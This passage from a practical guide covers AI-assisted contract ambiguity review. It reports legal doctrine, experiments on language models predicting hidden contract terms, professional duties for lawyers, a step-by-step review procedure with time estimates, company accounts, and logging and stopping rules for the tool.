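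In *Beacon Construction v. United States* (1963), the contract documents were inconsistent about the weatherstripping on a housing project, and the builder and the government disagreed about it. The US Court of Claims ruled against the builder. It said that bidders need not ask about every small doubt, but that a bidder who sees an obvious, significant discrepancy must raise it if he intends to "bridge the crevasse in his own favor".

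The rule prevents a contractor from bidding low on the cheaper reading and then charging extra for the more expensive one. Under it, whether an ambiguity was obvious depends on what a reasonable contractor would have noticed, so a tool's flag doesn't make a subtle problem obvious. But a dated report listing the discrepancy would make it hard to argue that nobody could have seen it. If most bidders come to use such tools, judges may also start to expect bidders to notice more. No court appears to have decided this yet.

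A bid team should therefore review the flags before the deadline for questions and have a lawyer pick out the contradictions and omissions that affect the price. The agency normally sends its answers to every bidder, so a question can reveal how a company plans to do the work. For an obvious discrepancy, asking is still better than doing the extra work unpaid.

### Letting a model predict the missing term

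A team could skip the question and let the model fill the gap based on what contracts usually contain. Arbel and Hoffman's experiment is the best test of how well that would work. They hid one clause in each of three real contracts: a rapper's deal with a booking agency, a law firm's fee agreement, and a supply contract between a bottle maker and a tea company. For each contract, they described a dispute that the hidden clause would have settled and asked readers to choose the right outcome from four options.

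| Readers | Share of hidden terms recovered |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges, with a median of 18.5 years in practice | 59% |
| Six language models | 88% |

The difference between lawyers and the public wasn't statistically significant, and on the bottle contract the lawyers did worse. The tea company had forecast that it would need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them after the supplier had made them. The hidden clause allowed the supplier to charge for stock made on a forecast. Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs* reports that 37.5% of the lawyers got this right, compared with 61.6% of the public. Many of the lawyers assumed that the buyer owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is a common arrangement but not what this contract said.

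The models made a similar mistake on a follow-up question. In 84 runs they correctly answered that the tea company had to pay, but when asked at what price, they were wrong every time. In 81 of those runs, the model chose the price stated at the front of the contract, but the hidden clause set either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage. Requirements often depend on this kind of detail. An invoicing system built on the models' answers would have billed the tea company the wrong amount.

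Across all three contracts, the models got the complete term right 54% of the time, meaning they answered both the main question and the follow-up correctly. The human readers did so about 26% of the time.

**Much of the models' success came from knowing what such contracts usually say.** When Arbel and Hoffman gave them only a contract's title and the dispute, they still chose the right answer 68% of the time. The researchers also rewrote the text around the gap in each contract to favour the opposite party. The models, which Arbel and Hoffman call "excessively obstinate", still gave the original answer 60% of the time.

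The models scored about 60% on the unusual terms in the 119 recent contracts, which fits this pattern. Arbel and Hoffman say this is still higher than any human group's score, but their human readers saw only the three original contracts, so nobody knows how lawyers would have done on the unusual terms.

The multiple-choice task was also easier than a delivery team's because the models chose from four options, which an analyst doesn't have. In a further test on 145 newly filed agreements, the models had to reconstruct the hidden clause themselves. Another model marked their answers and judged 53% successful when they had only a description of the dispute, and about 61% when they also had the contract. Reading the whole contract had raised their success rate by only about seven percentage points.

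### The case for using predictions in court, and the reply

Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's prediction as evidence. When a contract doesn't address an issue, a judge already has to estimate what the parties would have agreed, and nobody can inspect the intuition behind that estimate. A party could run the contract through a model and disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the settings. The other party could run its own version, and the judge would weigh both and give reasons. Parties could also name a model in the contract, just as they now choose a governing law, and check before signing how it would fill each gap.

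Critics of using language models to interpret contracts think the method measures too little and its results vary too much. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) re-examined whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", a question that a US judge had put to chatbots in an insurance case. They asked GPT-3.5 the question 1,000 times in formal English and 1,000 times in casual English. The formal version produced 12% "yes" and 8% "no", while the casual version produced 7% "yes" and 42% "no", so a judge who phrased the question casually could have received the opposite advice. The remaining answers were "maybe".

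Newer models may be more consistent than GPT-3.5, but their answers still sometimes conflict. In the test on 145 agreements, Arbel and Hoffman asked the models once whether one party should win and once whether the other should. The two answers were consistent only about 85% of the time.

Grimmelmann and colleagues also argued that no experiment could show whether a model had interpreted a contract correctly, because there is no answer key for legal meaning. They were replying to earlier work by Arbel and Hoffman, who then designed the hidden-term experiment in response. It does supply an answer key, which is a real advance, but only because the parties had agreed on the term and written it down. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their results reveal little about gaps where the parties disagreed or didn't want a court to decide, and they suspect that such gaps account for most live disputes.

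The most important practical objection for a delivery team comes from Grimmelmann and colleagues, who ask why parties who can foresee a dispute well enough to choose a model and a prompt for it don't simply negotiate the point. A court has to decide years later with whatever evidence is left, when the parties' own accounts are biased by what they stand to gain, but a delivery team can usually email the customer and ask what was meant. Even if model predictions turn out to be good evidence in court, they are a poor substitute for the customer's answer.

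### Using a prediction in requirements

A model's prediction is still useful for drafting the question to the customer. If the model predicts 30 days and the team can work with that, the contract manager can propose 30 days instead of sending an open question. The team should label the requirement "assumed" until the customer confirms it, and note who is responsible for getting the answer.

If the team has to start work without an answer, it can build on the assumption as long as the choice is easy to reverse. A wrong guess about a notice period does little harm if the period is stored as a setting, which takes a minute to change. But a guess about where data must be stored could determine the design of the whole system, and a prediction that is wrong one time in eight, or four times in ten on an unusual deal, is not reliable enough to base that design on. Whoever would have to pay for the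 rework should decide whether to proceed on the assumption.

The team shouldn't treat agreement between several models as conclusive, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The six models' errors had an average correlation of 0.54, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated. Disagreement is more informative, because it suggests that the contract doesn't clearly support one answer and that a person should review the question soon. The team should also be wary of predictions about heavily negotiated clauses, because in a bespoke deal one party has often fought to remove the usual term.

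### What lawyers owe their clients

A lawyer who uses a model to review a contract remains responsible for the advice. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how the ABA's existing model rules apply to generative AI. The opinion isn't itself binding, since each state sets its own rules, but most states' rules follow the ABA's closely. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) lists several state bodies that have issued similar guidance. It also cites *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, as evidence that courts can punish careless use of AI under existing duties.

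*Competence* means that lawyers must understand what the tool can and can't do and check its output. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, Opinion 512 says that a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts needn't reread them all if the lawyer has already checked its summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. This supports the kind of local trial described earlier, but the trial has to test the task the tool will be used for, because accurate summaries don't show that a tool notices missing deadlines.

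Senior lawyers must also supervise the people who use the tool. Restrepo and colleagues mention a Massachusetts case in which a senior lawyer tried to blame interns for invented citations. In contract review, the more likely failure is that a junior lawyer or analyst dismisses a flag and nobody with legal authority sees the decision. A supervisor should read the dismissed flags on payment, liability and termination, as well as the questions that go to the customer.

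Confidentiality comes up before anyone runs the tool. Opinion 512 requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before putting client information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough. Many commercial agreements also forbid either party to disclose the terms to third parties, and the company that runs the model is a third party, so someone should read the confidentiality clause before uploading the contract.

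In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct imposes the same three duties in general terms. Solicitors must be competent, remain accountable for the work of people they supervise, and keep clients' affairs confidential. The Law Society's guide *Generative AI: the essentials* advises firms not to put confidential data into free online tools they don't control. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a case about invented citations, the High Court said that lawyers must check AI-assisted research against authoritative sources, and that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure they do. The ruling concerned court work, but a solicitor who gave a client unchecked AI advice on a contract would have trouble arguing for a lower standard.

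The EU's AI Act probably doesn't add a duty of human oversight for ordinary contract review. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, and it mentions automation bias. The list of high-risk uses includes helping judges to interpret facts and law, and similar uses in arbitration and other forms of dispute resolution. A company or law firm checking its own commercial contracts isn't on the list. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026, but a delay wouldn't affect tools outside the list.

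The same software can be classified differently depending on how it is used. If an arbitrator used the same model to decide what "reasonable efforts" required, as a contract clause naming a model might encourage, the system could well count as high-risk. A vendor that sells one product to both delivery teams and arbitrators would then need to meet the oversight rules for the arbitrators' version. A buyer should ask which uses the vendor designed the product for.

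## Running the review on a live contract

A firm can use a good tool badly, for example by letting analysts write requirements from every clause the tool didn't flag. Nobody seems to have tested a complete review procedure on live contracts. The procedure below is an inference from experiments on its separate steps and from companies' accounts of their own reviews. It assumes the vendor has a contract manager, a lawyer, a delivery lead and an analyst. In a small firm one person may fill two of these roles, but whoever runs the tool shouldn't be the only one to sign off the results.

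### Who does what, in order

1. **The contract manager gathers the contract and every document it refers to.** That includes schedules, amendments, price lists and any master agreement that defines the terms. The manager lists whatever is missing, because each gap will produce flags that nobody can resolve. The manager also checks that the customer allows AI tools. Some customers of the German software company XITASO forbid them, as Steghöfer (2026) reports in *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer*.
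2. **The lawyer and the delivery lead read the high-stakes clauses.** They work separately and save their lists before either sees a flag, which guards against anchoring. These clauses usually cover payment, acceptance, deadlines, liability and termination, plus anything that would be expensive to change later, such as where the data must be stored.
3. **The analyst runs the tool.** It should be the version that passed a local trial, with the same settings and with all the documents from step 1. The analyst also runs the checklist of terms that the contract ought to contain.
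4. **The analyst merges duplicate flags.** If 12 clauses require written notice and none says whether email counts, the customer should get one question. The merged entry still has to list all 12 clauses, because the customer may accept email for a service change but want a letter for termination.
5. **The analyst sends each flag to the right expert.** Questions about legal effect, such as whether a report is a precondition of payment, go to the lawyer. Questions about numbers, formats and standards go to the delivery lead, who may pass them to an engineer. A word like "promptly" goes to both.
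6. **The contract manager approves the list of questions.** By then the experts have decided which flags to answer from the contract, which to leave alone and which to raise with the customer. The lawyer reads the list before it leaves the company.
7. **The contract manager records the answers.** Each entry has the customer's own words, the name of the person who answered, the date and the clauses affected. The lawyer notes whether the answer needs a signed amendment.
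8. **The delivery lead and the lawyer release the clauses.** Requirements gathering starts on a clause only after both have signed it off. They can release clauses in batches, so that an open question about invoices doesn't delay work on the help desk.

A clause without flags needs the same two signatures as any other, because the tool may have missed an ambiguity or settled a question wrongly. If the firm decides that nobody will read the low-stakes clauses, the record should label them "not read" so that the analysts who use them know to be careful. A spreadsheet that turns a row green when there are no flags makes a clause look cleared even if nobody has read it.

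### How many hours it takes

Suppose a contract has 400 sentences, of which 100 are ambiguous. At ConRAP's rates, the tool would flag 97 of the ambiguous sentences and 180 of the 300 clear ones, for a total of 277 flags and 3 misses. If a reviewer needs two minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 9 hours, compared with 10 hours to read every sentence at 90 seconds each.

A better tool might flag 20% of the clear sentences and still miss only 3 ambiguities. It would raise 157 flags, which would take about 5 hours to review. No published test appears to show a tool doing that well on real contracts.

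The table compares four ways of working. The third row gives the figures for the procedure above if 80 of the sentences are in high-stakes clauses. The fourth row gives the figures if the reader notices 85 of the 100 ambiguities unaided and then skips the flags on those sentences.

| Way of working | Hours at ConRAP's rates | Hours if 20% of clear sentences are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything, without the tool | 10 | 10 |
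| One person checks the flags and reads nothing else | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Two people read the high-stakes clauses, then one checks all the flags | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| One person reads everything, then checks the remaining flags | 16.5 | 12.5 |

At ConRAP's rates, relying on the flags alone saves 46 minutes and leaves three ambiguities undetected. If each miss leads to more than about 15 minutes of extra work on average, reading the whole contract would have taken less time overall. With the better tool, the saving is nearly five hours, and the firm still saves time overall if the average miss adds less than about 95 minutes. That could be acceptable for a low-value contract on familiar terms.

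Even the 46-minute saving may not be real, because it disappears if a flag takes 130 seconds to check instead of 120. In the test by Singhal and colleagues, ConRAP left about three open questions for each sentence it would have flagged. At two minutes a flag, the reviewer has about 40 seconds for each question, which isn't long if they have to search a schedule. Merging duplicates should help, but nobody has measured by how much.

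Ninety seconds may be too short for careful reading as well. ConRAP's labellers took about 4.8 minutes a sentence, and at that pace reading this contract would take 32 hours. If checking a flag took as long, checking only the flags would take 22 hours, about a third less.

The flags save time only if the share of sentences flagged is smaller than the time to read a sentence divided by the time to check a flag. In the example that limit is 90 ÷ 120, or 75%, and ConRAP flags 69%. A firm can time the reading of 20 sentences and the checking of 20 flags on its own contract and find out within an hour or two whether the flags would save time.

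**At ConRAP's rates, the tool is mainly useful as a second look.** In the fourth row of the table, the reader checks another 195 flags after reading the contract. This takes 6.5 hours and could find up to 15 more ambiguities, at about 27 minutes each. With the better tool, only 75 flags are left to check, and each further ambiguity takes about 10 minutes to find. Both figures assume that the reader recognises every good flag. Spending 27 minutes is worthwhile for a clause that decides whether the customer has to pay, but not for the wording of a vendor's dress code.

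### How companies organise their reviews

Companies that have described their own reviews also keep people in charge of the result. But most of them use the tool to compare a contract with something their experts have already written, which is easier than looking for ambiguity.

The UK law firm Shoosmiths (2026) built a tool called Project Apollo that marks up contracts against a playbook, a set of rules for what a contract should contain and how to fix it. Each change comes with an explanation based on the firm's guidance, and a senior lawyer reviews and signs off all output. A playbook can have hundreds of rules, according to Microsoft's *How Shoosmiths is turning legal expertise into AI-powered advantage*. Tony Randle, a director at the firm, says there the model is very good at noticing when a contract breaks a rule, but that "it doesn't need to be a lawyer".

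Randle estimates, from the firm's earlier work with AI, that this kind of review can save three to five hours per document. The team piloting Apollo handles about 3,000 documents a year, or roughly 13 a working day. If senior lawyers sign off on that many, the time they spend on each matters as much as the requirement to sign, but neither account includes that figure.

OpenAI's finance team uses a similar arrangement for signed customer contracts, whose number grew from hundreds a month to more than a thousand within six months. According to OpenAI (2025), an AI agent extracts the dates and billing terms overnight and marks anything non-standard, with reasons and references. Finance experts then confirm how the company should record the revenue. OpenAI says this halved the review time, but doesn't say how many unusual terms the agent missed.

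Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* describes a good example of step 5 from marketing. Anthropic's marketing staff first run their drafts through a tool that labels each problem as low, medium or high risk. The draft then goes to the right lawyer with the labels attached. Turnaround fell from two or three days to 24 hours, and lawyers still read every blog post. A contract team could likewise use the labels to decide who looks first and still have someone read the text. For contracts, Anthropic's legal department uses Claude to compare versions and suggest wording from its playbook, which it says has cut the work from hours to minutes per agreement.

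All of these accounts are promotional, and none includes an error rate. The savings also may not carry over to reviewing for ambiguity. A playbook gives the reviewer a rule to check each flag against, but no rule settles whether "any changes" includes a corrected typing error.

Steghöfer's study is closer to a delivery team's work and reports more openly on what went wrong. Steghöfer, head of research at XITASO, interviewed eight of its 17 product owners, the people who decide what a development team builds next. All eight were chosen because they already used AI, so they may be more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues.

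The company's tender team used to spend four hours evaluating a tender and now spends 30 minutes. A complex tender can have 30 documents of 20 to 30 pages each, so nobody is reading more than a small part of it in that time. That may be fine for deciding whether to bid. But the tool doesn't show where in the documents its findings come from, and one of its two users complained that this makes them hard to verify. A team that later used the tool's summary to write requirements couldn't trace it back to specific clauses.

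Another product owner uploaded an AI-written description of a feature without reading it, and the developer objected to how technical it was. In a third case, a generated description contained the wrong assumption that users must register every time they log in. An experienced product owner noticed the error, but a less obvious one about a contract term could easily have gone unnoticed.

The interviews also suggest that customers limit how much time a tool can save. One product owner said that the feedback cycle with the customer can't be sped up at will, and another had seen no change in the number of rounds a team needs to refine its requirements. This is a reason to send the customer the few questions that affect the design before the analyst has worked through all 277 flags. It also helps if the developers can see the questions and answers. At XITASO, they usually received the finished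 text but not the conversation with the AI system that had produced it.

### Which tasks need the most oversight

Language models need more supervision when helping to decide what an unclear term should mean than when finding one. *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who work with requirements, which about 130 started and 57 finished. Respondents generally rated AI as useful and low in harm for detecting incomplete or unclear requirements, but saw more potential for harm when it weighs trade-offs or helps stakeholders reach agreement.

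These are opinions from late 2024 and early 2025, and only 39% of respondents had used AI to check requirements. The low harm rating may also reflect how easy it is to dismiss a bad flag. Respondents would seldom have known about an ambiguity the tool missed.

Levy, Winokur and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering*, compared GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3 with experienced systems engineers and reached a similar division of work. The models gave quick, consistent first assessments of how a requirement was written, but the researchers concluded that experts were still essential for resolving ambiguity, understanding context and making trade-offs. The researchers didn't ask the models whether a requirement was correct, because that depends on knowledge of the subject. Newer models may assess the writing better, but somebody would still need to tell them what the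 customer wants.

The widest comparison of tasks is *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* by Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026). It covers five tasks, none of which involves contracts.

Five small open models sorted app reviews. Their best F1 score was 0.74 for telling feature requests from bug reports, but only 0.55 for recognising which quality a review was about, such as usability or security, probably because users often imply these qualities without naming them. The same models then wrote requirements from the reviews and averaged 3.1 out of 5. Their text was clear, but they sometimes added requirements that no user had asked for.

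GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 instead searched developers' discussions about the Rust programming language for messages related to a given project goal or a more concrete task. With the better of two prompts, 91% of GPT-5.5's top five suggestions for a task were right, compared with 73% for a goal. Both models also explained the links they found, and the explanations averaged a little over 4 out of 5 for correctness and evidence.

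Dąbrowski and colleagues conclude that oversight should depend on the task, with the closest checks on work that combines several documents or produces new text. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Small models wrote the requirements and large ones found the links, so some of the difference between those tasks may be a difference between models. The comparisons within each group are more convincing, and in both groups the models did worse when the connection was less explicit. The link test measured how often a suggested link was right, but it could not measure recall, the share of true links the models found, because nobody knew how many related messages there were.

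The next table applies these results to a contract review. The right-hand column is an inference, since none of the three studies tested it.

| Task for the model | Oversight it needs |
|---|---|
| Listing unclear terms | A person checks every flag, and someone also reads the unflagged clauses that matter |
| Linking a requirement to its clause | A person opens the clause; general duties such as "reasonable efforts" need more care than specific ones |
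| Writing a requirement from a clause | A person compares each detail with the clause and with the customer's answer |
| Deciding whether to ask, redraft or leave a term vague | The experts decide, and the model at most suggests options |

### What to log

The log has to let somebody who wasn't there work out why a requirement says what it says. For each contract, the team should record the documents it had, those it couldn't get, and the version and settings of the tool. For each flag, it should record:

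- the exact words and every clause in which they appear
- whether a person or the tool found the problem first
- who judged it, when, and how long it took
- the decision, the reason for it, and the clause or answer that settles the point

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its *Human review* guidance that organisations should log when a reviewer overrides an automated decision and what the reviewer considered. The guidance isn't about checking commercial contracts, but the same record is useful here. When a change request or dispute arrives, the team should also note in the log whether the tool had flagged the clause. This is the only way to learn about ambiguities that neither the tool nor the reviewers noticed.

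### When to stop using the tool

The lists from step 2 can be used to test the tool on every contract without extra work. Suppose the two experts find 20 ambiguities in the high-stakes clauses without help, and the tool flags 17 of them. If its recall were 97%, it would miss three or more out of 20 only about 2% of the time, so it is probably doing worse on this contract than in the published test. Its recall may be even lower on ambiguities that the experts also missed, since those are likely to be harder to find.

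The team should agree on its stopping rules before the review starts, when nobody is under deadline pressure. The thresholds below fit the 400-sentence example and would need adjusting for other contracts.

| What the log shows | What to stop |
|---|---|
| The tool missed three or more of 20 ambiguities that people found unaided | Using the flags to decide what to read |
| Fewer than a third of the flags hold up | Checking flags to save time, because plain reading is now faster |
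| The tool quoted words that aren't in the contract | Its search for answers; people reopen every question it closed |
| The supplier changed the model, or someone changed the prompt | All use, until the tool passes its fixed test again |
| Contract text went to a system that the customer hasn't allowed | All use, and the lawyer decides whom to tell |

The first two results don't rule out using the tool for a second look after a full reading. An invented quotation is more serious, because it can hide a real question. A simple program can compare every quotation with the contract text, so it makes sense to check them all.

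### How misuse shows in the records

Some reviews complete every step on paper without anyone examining the contract. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment case in which a manager clicks to reject a candidate because an automated system gave a low score. The regulator doesn't count that click as meaningful involvement, and a contract reviewer who just clicks "accept" 277 times has done no more than the manager.

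A reviewer who accepted every flag probably didn't check them carefully. At ConRAP's rates, about 180 of the 277 flags in the example would be false alarms, so a careful reviewer would dismiss roughly two in three. Time stamps can also show whether the review was rushed, since someone who closed all 277 flags in an hour spent an average of 13 seconds on each.

Anthropic suggests that legal teams judge a pilot partly by how often a lawyer keeps Claude's draft without a meaningful rewrite. That rate could be high because the drafts are good or because lawyers have stopped reading them, so a team that uses this measure should have a second person check some of the unchanged drafts.

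If every question on the final list came from the tool, the experts may have skipped their own reading or read the contract with the tool's flags in view. One such contract is weak evidence of this. If experts would find 20 ambiguities in a contract, a tool with 97% recall would catch all of them about half the time, but it would do so on five such contracts in a row only about 5% of the time. The experts should also be adding questions about missing clauses.

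Each requirement should cite a clause number or a dated answer from the customer, not the tool's answer. Suppose a requirement says that notices go out 30 days before a change and gives its source as "AI review, question 114". The 30 days might come from the notice clause, the clause about prices, or what such contracts usually say. Searching the requirements for the tool's name will find most entries like this in a few minutes, and the delivery lead should send each one back to the analyst before anyone builds from it.
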